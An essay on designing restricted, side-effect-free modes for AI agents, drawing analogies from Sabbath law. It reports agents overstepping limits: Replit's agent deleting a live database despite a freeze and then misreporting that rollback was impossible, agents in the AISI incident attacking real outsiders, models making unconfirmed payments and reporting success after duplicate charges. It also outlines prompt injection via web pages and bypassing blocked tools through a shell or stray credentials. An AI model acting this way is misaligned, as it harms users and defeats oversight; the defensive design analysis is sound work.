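In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting software. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the project was also under a "code and action freeze". The agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

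The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the agent had just been mistaken about the rollback and a language model will usually supply a reason when asked for one.

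Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced three changes: automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollbacks, and a planning-only mode. The freeze therefore seems to have been only an instruction, since Replit was still developing a mode that blocked changes. Separating the databases does the most to prevent a repeat, because an agent working on a development copy can't reach the live database to delete it.

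Instructions reduce violations. In Lim and Neo's test with locked files, an explicit rule stopped two of the three models from tampering with the lock. However, a perfect record over 100 sessions doesn't rule out a violation rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate would still have a 5% chance of completing all 100 without a violation (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 such sessions a month would see about 300 violations.

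Instructions are still worth writing when stronger protections are in place. They can tell the agent that a lock is deliberate and not a fault to repair, and they can cover requirements that are hard to express as permissions, such as not alarming a customer.

### The Model Context Protocol's four hints

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and a client, the application that runs the agent, decides how to use them. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four labels describing what a tool does:

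| Label | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
| `destructiveHint` | If it changes something, could it destroy and not just add? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
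| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Check what comes back for untrusted content |

By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Many servers provide no labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The protocol's maintainers call the labels hints because a server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. During discussion of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The compromise was that clients must distrust labels unless they trust the server. The maintainers say the labels "aren't enforcement" and recommend network controls or sandboxing to anyone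 who needs a guarantee.

An effect label resembles a manufacturer's own statement that its oven suits the Sabbath, made before a certifier such as STAR-K has examined the oven. The maintainers don't make this comparison. A false label can be worse than none, because a client should ask for confirmation before running an unlabelled tool but may run a tool falsely marked as read-only without asking.

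Even accurate labels have limits, because each describes a single tool and the danger often comes from a combination of tools. The maintainers cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A tool that searches email is fairly safe by itself. But if the same agent can also read web pages and post messages, an attacker could plant an instruction on a page that makes the agent send them the user's email.

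The four labels also don't cover charges or logging. A server's developer could honestly mark the lookup of the 200 company records as read-only, even though it runs up a bill and adds entries to the access log.

Clients mostly use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. According to the maintainers, no client lets users filter tools by label. The closest equivalent is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on.

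### Why sending an email counts as destructive

A more detailed set of labels appears in research by Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop in which every tool belongs to one of four classes:

| Class | What the tool does | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
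| Read | Looks at stored data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a meeting | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete a meeting, send an email, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

Kovalenko and Redchych classify a tool by its consequences rather than its mechanism. By that standard, sending an email is destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. The Model Context Protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a server's developer could reasonably label the same tool non-destructive. An operator who relies on these labels therefore needs to know which definition each label follows.

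The distinction between pure and read tools may be the most useful part of the scheme for restricted modes. A read-only mode can allow both. A no-side-effects mode can allow pure tools freely, since their only side effect is the computing time they use, but the operator has to check who will see each read tool's requests and what they will cost.

Each EffectWorld tool also declares whether it is safe to repeat and which data it reads and writes. A program can then replay an agent's calls and check, without human judgment, that the user confirmed every destructive call, that the agent repeated no write that is unsafe to repeat, and that it read the relevant data before every write.

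### What happened with unfamiliar tools

Kovalenko and Redchych used this world to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 3,000 office tasks and a larger collection of public examples. They tested it on 498 new office tasks and on 547 shopping tasks with tools it had never seen. In every test, the prompt stated the rules, including the one about confirming irreversible actions.

On the office tasks, training raised success from 53% to 99%. The untrained model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation, and the first trained version made none.

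Training worked less well on the shopping tasks. The main recipe raised success from 74% to 83%, but it also raised the number of unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds from 7 to 24. The model had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools, rather than before irreversible actions in general. When a task involved buying something, every version trained from the raw model this way tended not to ask for confirmation, and some paid a second time after the user objected to the wording of an answer.

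Until then, only the checking program had used the effect labels, and the model had never seen them. So in another version, the researchers added the labels to the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the office training examples, to make the model less likely to tie the habit to a name. That version made 19 unconfirmed destructive calls instead of 24, which isn't a statistically significant improvement. A version trained to decline requests its tools couldn't serve made 64.

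Three other small models showed the same pattern. They made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed destructive calls on the shopping tasks before training, and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. The untrained versions completed only 8% to 14% of the tasks, so part of the increase may come from having more chances to make such calls. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen3-4B, which completed three quarters of the tasks before training.

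The study covers only one training domain and models with up to 4 billion parameters. Its simulated user also approves every proposal it recognizes, even one about the wrong item. Much larger models may well respond better to labels.

The researchers' checking program found all 24 of Qwen3-4B's unconfirmed calls by comparing the tools' declarations with the conversation record. A harness with the same information could have refused those calls before they ran. If labels are true, they are therefore likely to be more dependable as rules for the harness than as advice to the model.

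### Modes that remove tools

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness in which the model proposes a call and separate software allows it, refuses it or asks the user. In read-only mode, the harness refuses any tool without a read-only flag. It makes this check before applying the user's other rules, so a broad permission granted earlier can't override the mode. It also refuses unknown tools and malformed requests. A stricter planning mode blocks changes to the agent's own memory and task list as well.

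Jin and colleagues don't treat instructions in ordinary language as a security boundary, and they claim no formal guarantee for their own system. Its read-only check still relies on the flag, so if someone has marked a tool incorrectly, the harness will enforce the incorrect marking.

Three commercial products show how differently companies draw the line:

| Mode | What the agent can't do | What it can still do |
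|---|---|---|
| Posit's Ask mode | Edit files, run R or Python code, or use any tool connected through the Model Context Protocol | Read files, search the web and suggest changes in the chat |
| Kuali's read-only mode | Create, submit, approve or delete records, or test integrations | Export records as spreadsheets or PDFs |
| Pulumi Neo's read-only mode | Deploy, update or destroy infrastructure | Write code, create branches and open pull requests |

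Posit's *Ask Mode* is for exploring a software project or asking questions about it. It guarantees that the assistant will not write to the project or the user's home directory. It refuses forbidden actions outright instead of asking for approval, even when a setting that normally approves everything is on. Posit recommends the mode for exploring code "with guaranteed no side effects", but this is broader than the guarantee, because the assistant can still search the web, which sends its queries to the search company.

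Kuali's software handles forms, documents and approvals. Kuali's *Read-only mode* explains that the software's connector normally gives an assistant 95 tools. In read-only mode, the connector hides every tool that changes something, along with a general command that could run any operation, so the assistant can't call them.

Kuali counts exports as reads because they leave its own records unchanged, but an export also creates a copy that Kuali's permissions no longer protect. Exports are harmless if the operator is worried only about lost or altered records, but exporting records that include staff salaries may be the most dangerous thing the agent can do.

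Kuali hides the tool for testing an integration (a connection to another system) because a test can have side effects, even though it sounds safer than exporting the whole database. Testing a connection to a payroll system, for instance, might send that system a real request. Kuali classified the tool by what it might do, which is a better guide than its name.

Neo is an agent from Pulumi, whose software manages cloud infrastructure. Pulumi uses "read-only mode" to mean that Neo can't change running infrastructure. In this mode, Neo can still open a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review and merge. Opening one stores data, notifies people and often starts automated tests, so the mode isn't strictly read-only.

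Pulumi suggests combining the mode with automatic approval, so that Neo can work unattended and leave a pull request for someone to review. This is reasonable if someone does review it. But some teams automatically merge and deploy changes once the tests pass. On such a team, nobody would review Neo's code before it reached the live system, so the mode would restrict very little.

### The shell

A shell runs typed commands, so an agent with access to one can do almost anything the computer's user can do. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Zup, a Brazilian company, blocked its in-house agent's file-deletion tool, this achieved little because the agent could delete the same files with a shell command. The team concluded that a restriction has to cover every tool capable of the same result.

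The agent needs a shell to run tests and build software, and would be much less useful without one, so Zup kept the shell and added controls. Administrators can block the shell or particular commands, developers can require approval for each command, and the system logs every command for later review.

A list of forbidden commands is hard to complete. An agent that is denied the usual delete command can still write a short program that deletes the file, or overwrite the file with an empty one. Posit instead allows only commands known to be read-only, so an unfamiliar command fails.

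Even a list of permitted commands needs care, because the same command can read or write depending on its options. The `find` command searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it erases the ones it finds. `git status`, one of Posit's examples of a read-only command, normally refreshes a small index file in the project folder. Hardly anyone would object to that, but it violates a literal guarantee of no writes to the project. A specification should either explicitly permit the refresh or use the option that turns it off.

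### Credentials

Restricting a credential's permissions protects a system more broadly than hiding a tool, because the restriction applies to every route that uses the credential. Kuali warns that its mode does not change the permissions of the API key, the secret code that identifies the user. If an administrator's key is stored in a settings file, an agent with shell access could read the file and send Kuali a deletion request without using the hidden tools. One tool that remains visible lists users' API keys, and if it reveals usable keys, the agent might not need the settings file.

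Kuali therefore recommends creating a separate user with narrower permissions and giving the agent that user's key. Kuali's servers would then reject the deletion however the request arrived. Neo's mode similarly starts with the user's permissions and removes the ability to make changes. A blocked operation fails, and Neo reports what it would have done.

The agent could use a database account on the failing server that can read tables but not alter them. That account could not delete anything, even if the agent read a persuasive instruction planted in a log or used a mislabelled tool.

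Credentials have their own typical failures. The available roles may be too broad, for example if the only role that can view a server's performance can also restart the server. Another file may contain a stronger credential. A read-only account also does not limit how much the agent reads, and one slow query can still hold up other users.

### Isolation and the AISI incident

A sandbox is an environment, often a virtual machine, that software keeps separate from other systems. If it has no outside connection, an agent can delete everything in it without affecting the live server. Of the four methods, isolation comes closest to meeting the definition of a no-side-effects mode, because its protection doesn't depend on which commands the agent finds or what it believes. The operator still has to control what leaves the sandbox, and to limit its computing power if it shares hardware with other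 systems.

A sandbox with an open internet connection gives much weaker protection, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 while testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models, each inside a virtual machine. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

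In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these involved its Claude Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, according to AISI's October report (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

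No agent broke out of its virtual machine or attacked AISI's own systems. The sandbox worked as designed, but the internet connection let the agents reach systems outside AISI. Several cases came close to a worse outcome, and AISI credits human vigilance rather than a technical barrier with preventing it. Its security team noticed the activity through general monitoring and stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

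An explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone might have helped. AISI had not given the agents one because it did not think this was clearly necessary for models with alignment training. Errors in some prompts led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits, but agents also overstepped in some correctly configured runs.

An instruction may not have been enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. An agent that misjudges where a boundary lies can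 cross it while reasoning that it has obeyed the rule.

These agents were trying to break into networks with their safety filters off, so the rate of ten runs in 122 is weak evidence of how often an agent reading server logs would do something similar. The lesson about the connection doesn't depend on the rate. AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access, added monitoring during each run and redesigned the evaluations. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

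Limiting an agent to a few approved websites is safer than open access but may not be enough. GitHub, for example, offers useful tools for download but also accepts code, comments and new accounts. The operator can install the tools an agent needs before the run, much as an observant household cooks on Friday, or keep copies on an internal server. The agent then doesn't need to contact outside servers.

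Complete isolation has drawbacks, two of which apply to the failing server. If the server fails only under heavy traffic, an idle copy may work perfectly, and the agent would then learn nothing about the failure. The copy may also contain customers' data, which the operator then has to protect in a second place.

### Combining the methods

A sensible arrangement for the failing server would use all four methods. The agent would work in a sandbox on copies of the logs, with one connection to the live server and a credential that only lets it read performance figures. The harness would offer only the tools the agent needs and check each call against labels that the operator has verified. In the prompt, the operator would explain the mode and tell the agent to report a refusal instead of trying to get around it. Measures such as dry runs and transactions become useful if the operator later wants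 to allow some changes.

The methods can fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk. Three protections that each stopped 99% of violations would let only one in a million through if their failures were independent. But one administrator key left in a readable file could defeat the instruction, the labels and the hidden tools at once. An agent that has decided to get around one restriction is also more likely than average to try to get around another.

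| Layer | What it guarantees | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing, though it makes violations less common | The agent ignores the rule, or misjudges whether it applies, as Replit's agent and Mythos 5 did |
| Effect label | Nothing by itself; a harness can refuse calls according to the label | The label is false, missing or silent about costs and records |
| Removed tool | The agent can't use that tool | A shell or another tool achieves the same result |
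| Restricted credential | The system refuses forbidden requests made with that credential, whatever route they take | The role is too broad, or the agent finds a stronger credential |
| Isolated environment | Nothing outside changes, as long as nothing connects the two and nobody carries the results out | Someone opens a connection for convenience, as AISI did to let agents download tools |

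## Dry runs, drafts and reversible actions

Instructions, labels, permissions and isolation are all meant to stop an agent from making a change. An operator may instead want the agent to prepare a change that the system holds for approval, or to make one that someone can reverse. Sabbath law offers a partial precedent for reversible changes, because it treats temporary writing less severely than lasting writing.

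### The pen whose ink fades

Doctors and soldiers sometimes have to write on the Sabbath. Ynetnews' *Combining technology and Jewish law* describes a pen that the Zomet Institute developed for them. The ink disappears after 72 hours, so they copy their notes once the Sabbath ends. Because the writing doesn't last, using the pen violates a rabbinic prohibition instead of a biblical one. Peninei Halakha's *Defining the Prohibition of Writing and Exploring Leniencies for Life-Threatening Situations* advises medical staff to use such a pen and, if possible, to hold it in an unusual way as well.

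Rabbis disagree about how long writing must survive to count as lasting. According to YUTorah's *The Melacha of Writing on Shabbat* (2010), Rashi seems to require that it survive a long time, while Maimonides seems to require only that it survive until the Sabbath ends. Rabbi Weiss objected that the pen fails by Maimonides' standard. Auerbach replied that writing matters only if the writer can rely on it being there when he needs it. Rabbi Mordechai Eliyahu, answering a question from Zomet's founder, compared the ink with the marks on the Tabernacle's boards, which showed where each board belonged and had to stay legible. He concluded that writing is lasting if it survives as long as people normally keep that kind of writing.

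Rabbi Shmuel Wosner added that it matters what removes the writing. He considered text on a computer screen lasting because it would stay there unless something else erased it. The distinction also matters in practice for operators. A temporary file that the system deletes automatically is safer than one the agent is supposed to delete, because the agent may crash first.

The ink doesn't vanish completely. Rabbi Yehuda Arel (2024, in Hebrew) answered a reader who had noticed that the purple writing left a yellowish trace. Arel repeated the experiment and could read the words with some effort. He still ruled that writing with the pen breaks only rabbinic law, because biblically forbidden writing must be both lasting and easy to see. The easily visible purple writing fades, and the trace that lasts is hard to read. This reasoning would not protect a patient's privacy, since someone who made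 the effort to read the trace would still learn the diagnosis.

Writing in fading ink also has immediate effects. A nurse can read the prescription and give the drug, which remains in the patient after the ink has faded. Likewise, a temporary change to a database is harmless only if nobody acts on it before it is undone. Engineers therefore try to keep unapproved changes where nobody else can see them.

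### Dry runs, private copies and transactions

A dry run computes a change without making it. If an agent wants to clear out old log files, the deletion program can do the following:

1. List the files in the folder.
2. Select those more than 90 days old.
3. Print their names and the space that deleting them would free.
4. Stop.

This takes little effort, but the program's author has to build the option in and make sure that it changes nothing. In that respect, a dry run is as trustworthy as an effect label. Dry runs also work badly for sequences in which later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, after a dry run of a program's installation, the agent can't test the program because it hasn't been installed.

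A private copy lets the agent's commands run for real but absorbs whatever they write. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, present a file system called BranchFS that works like this:

1. The system creates an empty layer on top of the real files.
2. When the agent reads a file it hasn't changed, it gets the real one.
3. When the agent first writes to a file, the system copies that file into the layer, and the agent uses the copy from then on.
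4. When the agent deletes a file, the system adds a marker to the layer that hides the real file.
5. To accept the work, the system applies the deletions and copies the changed files back. To reject it, the system discards the layer.

Creating a layer took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, because the system copies nothing in advance. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) contrasts this with coding agents' usual approach of duplicating the whole project, which wastes storage on files the agent never changes.

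Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data. Their file system, YoloFS, holds all changes until the user accepts them, which the agent can't do itself. After each command, it also shows the agent which files changed and lets the agent undo the changes.

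The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal. For example, it detected that a deployment script had deleted the source code after copying it, but treated the deletion as part of deployment. The real files were still intact, so the user could reject the change. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, and both agents and users would probably miss more damage in larger ones.

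Private copies have two important gaps. They can't undo an agent reading a password, so YoloFS asks the user before letting a command read sensitive locations. Discarding a layer also doesn't recall anything the agent has sent over the network, as Wang and Zheng acknowledge.

A transaction covers more kinds of effect by grouping them, so that the system either completes the whole group or cancels it. In an example from Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation:

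1. The system makes the reservations immediately, since it can cancel them later.
2. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is in a queue.
3. When the agent has finished, the system closes the list of effects and checks that no earlier work on the same bookings is still under way.
4. If all is well, it sends the email. If the flight booking failed, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

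In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, Atomix sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. This works only if a developer has correctly marked sending email as irreversible. A hotel reservation would break a no-side-effects mode even if the agent later cancelled it, because another traveller may find the hotel full before the cancellation, and the hotel may charge a fee.

Such systems are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

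### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies transactions to an agent's entire task. Its main example resembles the one about the failing server. An agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and drafts a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may give away the key.

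Cordon intercepts each call just before the harness passes it to a tool, when the agent's exact request is available and the call has not yet had any effect. It determines whether to make a change permanent later, once it can examine the whole task, including which earlier data went into each message.

| Effect | During the task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting files, directly or through a command | Cordon makes the change in a private copy | It applies or discards the change |
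| Sending a message or changing an outside service | Cordon puts the request in an outbox | It sends or cancels the request |
| Reading data | The read happens immediately, and Cordon tracks where the data goes | There is nothing to hold back |
| Using a tool whose effects Cordon can't observe | Cordon blocks the call or records a violation | It can't promise to reverse anything |

To evaluate Cordon, Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of harm, including hidden writes to sensitive files, leaked secrets and mass deletions. The agent used DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26.

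That perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of harm that Cordon's rules describe and built their own versions of the rival defences. The result does show that examining a whole task can catch harm that no single call reveals, but not how Cordon would handle an attack that its designers hadn't thought of.

The researchers tested rollback in 15 trials by letting an agent make a bad change, reversing it and checking whether the task could continue. Cordon reversed the change in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 trials but failed when the agent had altered file permissions, which Git doesn't fully restore.

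Cordon had little effect on the agent's success rate in ordinary work. The rate rose from 87.5% to 90% on part of one standard benchmark and stayed at 100% on part of another. On the risky workflows, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the simulated user approved everything. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the user rejected risky requests, because those runs ended early.

### Sending each effect only once

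An outbox controls whether a payment request goes out, but if the bank's reply never arrives, the agent doesn't know whether the bank has paid. Trying again may pay the bill twice, and giving up may leave it unpaid.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this problem with nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and a database. Li introduced twelve kinds of fault over 25,930 runs and compared what each agent did with a complete record of what the services had carried out. A duplicate charge counted even if the agent later refunded it. The six strongest models did very well with one kind of fault and badly with two others:

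| What happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The request was delayed and took effect 90 seconds later | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

When a reply was lost, the strong models checked whether the action had happened, saw that it had, and stopped. When the request was delayed, they also checked, saw that the action hadn't happened, and tried again, and then the original request arrived.

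Li proves that checking alone can't solve this, because a delayed request looks exactly like a lost one until it takes effect. An agent that always completes the task when a request is lost must therefore send a second one, and it will also do so when the first is delayed for long enough.

The solution is an idempotency key, a unique code attached to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once, so repeating it is harmless. When Li let every service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. The harness should therefore attach a key when an effect enters the outbox and use the same key for every attempt.

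Other remedies were less effective. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of runs, compared with 92% when using keys without waiting. Software that automatically repeated failed requests without telling the model cut the success rate from 72% to 50%.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate payment, the agent reported completing the task, so an operator should check the bank's records and not just the agent's report. Li's percentages describe what happens after a fault, so they don't show how often agents pay twice in ordinary use, where most requests go through normally.

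### Five planned actions

Suppose an online shop's agent is preparing an order from a new supplier. It plans to look up the supplier with an outside credit-rating service, edit the shop's price list, insert the order into a database, pay a $4,000 deposit and email the supplier a confirmation.

| Action | Can the system hold it back? | What can anyone do afterwards? | What might a rehearsal reveal? |
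|---|---|---|---|
| Query the rating service | No, because the agent needs the answer | Nothing | The supplier's name, immediately |
| Edit the price list | Yes, in a private copy | Restore the old file, though customers may have seen the new prices | Nothing |
| Insert the order | Yes, in a database transaction | Delete the row, unless someone has already acted on it | A gap in the order numbers |
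| Pay the deposit | Yes, in an outbox | Ask for a refund, perhaps minus a fee | The payee and amount, if the rehearsal contacts the bank |
| Send the email | Yes, in an outbox | Send a correction | The draft, if colleagues share the mailbox |

The query is the only action that has to go outside the shop during the rehearsal, even though it is the only one that changes none of the shop's data. The operator can approve it separately or give the agent a local copy of the ratings. The harness could also invent an answer, but if it invents a good rating when the real one is poor, the rest of the plan is useless.

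The order numbers have a gap because some databases, including PostgreSQL, don't reuse a number after cancelling an insertion. If the agent rehearses order 1,041 and abandons it, the next customer gets 1,042. The gap is slight but visible, like the pen's yellow trace, so a no-side-effects mode has to either list it as a permitted side effect or have the agent rehearse on a copy of the database.

The actions also depend on one another. The email should quote the payment's reference number, which doesn't exist until the bank has paid. The draft therefore needs a blank for the harness to fill in, and whoever approves the email has to do so before the number is there.

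When the operator approves the plan, the harness should update the file and the database first, then pay, then send the email. If the payment fails, the harness can still restore the file, delete the row and discard the email. If the email fails after the payment, the money has already gone. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no system coordinating several outside services can guarantee that either all of them act or none do, so a transaction can't ensure that the payment and the email both go through or neither does.

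The operator must be the one who decides whether to release the effects. If the harness sent everything in the outbox automatically when the restricted mode ended at 07:00, the outbox would work like a timer that the agent had set for itself.

### When the world moves on

A dry run reflects the state of the system when it was run. Suppose a dry run at 17:00 lists 200 inactive customer accounts to delete, and the operator approves the list the next morning. If one of those customers placed an order overnight, the approved plan would delete an active account.

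The risk grows quickly with the size of the plan and the length of the wait. If a plan depends on n records, and each changes independently at an average rate of r times an hour, the chance that none has changed after t hours is

P = e^(−nrt).

If each of 200 records changes about once every 1,000 hours, the probability that none has changed is 82% after one hour but only 6% after 14 hours. A large plan that waits overnight will almost always be out of date in some way.

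The harness can record what the plan relied on and check it again before releasing anything. Atomix cancels a transaction if other work has changed something it read. Cordon checks that the files it is about to install still match the list it made before committing. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) requires a task to meet its stated conditions before its effects become permanent. If the task fails to meet them, its effects are reversed or compensated for.

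It is better to check the conditions that matter than to cancel after any change, which would make large plans almost impossible to carry out. If a customer has only corrected her postcode, her account may still be inactive, and the deletion can go ahead. If she has placed an order, the harness should drop her account from the list. A change that makes the plan larger or different needs a new approval.

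### When the approver stops reading

Holding effects back protects the operator only if someone reviews them properly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that some had given up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do.

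Asking people to set their own rules beforehand doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let users decide which kinds of action an agent could take without asking, which needed approval and which were forbidden. Agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

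Asking fewer questions can help. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.9 times per task, but 0.4 times with YoloFS, because the user could review the changes together at the end. However, the user then has a longer list to review, and an agent trying to get a harmful change approved could hide it among hundreds of trivial ones.

How the system presents the list therefore matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action the system will take and the combined result of the steps so far, with links to the evidence. For the supplier's order, the request might read: "You said to make no commitments to new suppliers before Friday. This will pay $4,000 to a new supplier and confirm the order." The operator would be much more likely to notice the problem in this request than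 in a log of five tool calls.

*Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user could recover from an action. The harness could then present the price list and the database row together, since someone can reverse both, but ask about the payment and the email one at a time. The harness should also limit how many unreviewed changes an agent may accumulate. If a person can carefully check about 20 in one sitting, the agent should stop at 20 and wait for review.

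## Exceptions, lost safety functions and who may end the mode

An emergency may not leave time for careful review. If a faulty program is filling the failing server's disk at 03:00, a read-only agent can see this but can't stop it. Sabbath law has long had rules on which emergencies justify an exception, and those about fires are especially detailed.

### Fire, money and danger to life

Saving life overrides the Sabbath. *The Laws Pertaining to [Saving Possessions from] a Fire on Shabbos*, a chapter of Rabbi Shneur Zalman of Liadi's code of Jewish law, applies this rule to fires. In some towns, a spreading fire attracted looters who might kill an owner defending his property. People there could put the fire out directly, even if they only suspected a danger to life, and the rabbi praises those who did so eagerly. If they were completely confident that nobody was in danger, they had to let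 it burn.

Protecting property is a weaker reason for an exception. Someone who puts out a fire only to save his property has to atone, and the code prescribes forty fasts, held on Mondays and Thursdays.

Grama falls in between, since Isserles allowed it only to avoid a great loss. According to Jachter, a later commentary applies this limit to all 39 melakhot, not just extinguishing, and a comparably great need, but not ordinary convenience, is enough even if no life is at risk.

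| What is at stake | What the law generally allows |
|---|---|
| A possible danger to life | Doing the forbidden work directly |
| Injury to many people | Breaking a rabbinic prohibition, such as the one against cooling glowing metal left in a public place |
| A great loss or comparable need | Causing the result indirectly |
| Convenience | Neither direct work nor grama |

The code's exceptions also depend on whether the person is in a state to judge. An owner whose house is burning may rescue only the food and utensils he needs for the rest of that Sabbath, plus any clothes he can wear. The Sages feared that if he were allowed to save everything, he would panic, forget what day it was and put out the fire. Neighbours whose houses have not caught fire are calmer, so they may rescue whatever they like.

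Some authorities drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear. They let people near a fire move their money, which is normally muktzeh. If this were forbidden, a man might decide he was breaking the law anyway and choose the quickest method, however serious the violation. Restricted modes carry a similar risk. If an engineer can't get one process stopped without switching off the whole mode, she will probably switch it off.

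### Who may use a grama device

The institutes apply these grades when they decide who should have their devices. According to its manual, Zomet's *Shabbat-phone* is only for medical, security and other essential needs, including some where life is clearly not at risk. In a full emergency, Israeli soldiers use an ordinary phone instead. Zomet's other grama products include hospital equipment, wheelchairs and vehicles for patrolling areas that are not exceptionally dangerous.

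The Institute for Science and Halacha supplied a hospital with a switch for calling a nurse. The switch releases a small flap outside the patient's door and uncovers a bulb that is already lit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A new use for old texts*.

STAR-K certifies a device that lets people with limited mobility use a stairlift on the Sabbath. STAR-K reasons that anyone would be allowed to operate a device indirectly if it produced no fire, heat or light, but still forbids this as degrading to the Sabbath, except for ailing or frail people who have no alternative.

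Rabbi Halperin's institute restricts the use of its wall switch so that onlookers don't conclude that every switch is allowed. The Jewish Link quotes the institute's explanation that it named the product "gerama switch" to reflect this limit, although the mechanism avoids grama. Sellers can also enforce such limits. Rabbi Hoffman told VINnews that Auerbach had the makers of the first grama phones sell them only to people permitted to use them.

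A restriction should never delay a rescue. *Using the telephone*, a guide for medical emergencies, says that callers should preferably lift the receiver in an unusual way, such as with an elbow, but should not look for alternatives when immediate help is essential. Zomet's Telegramma, a device that lets doctors and security staff use a smartphone by grama, takes about four seconds to dial. According to Israel National News, its app also has a red button that dials instantly. A commenter on the VINnews article worried that such products could lead to a death if people came to believe they couldn't use an ordinary phone in an emergency. Likewise, engineers should know how to override a restricted mode before they need to.

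### The oven that no longer turns itself off

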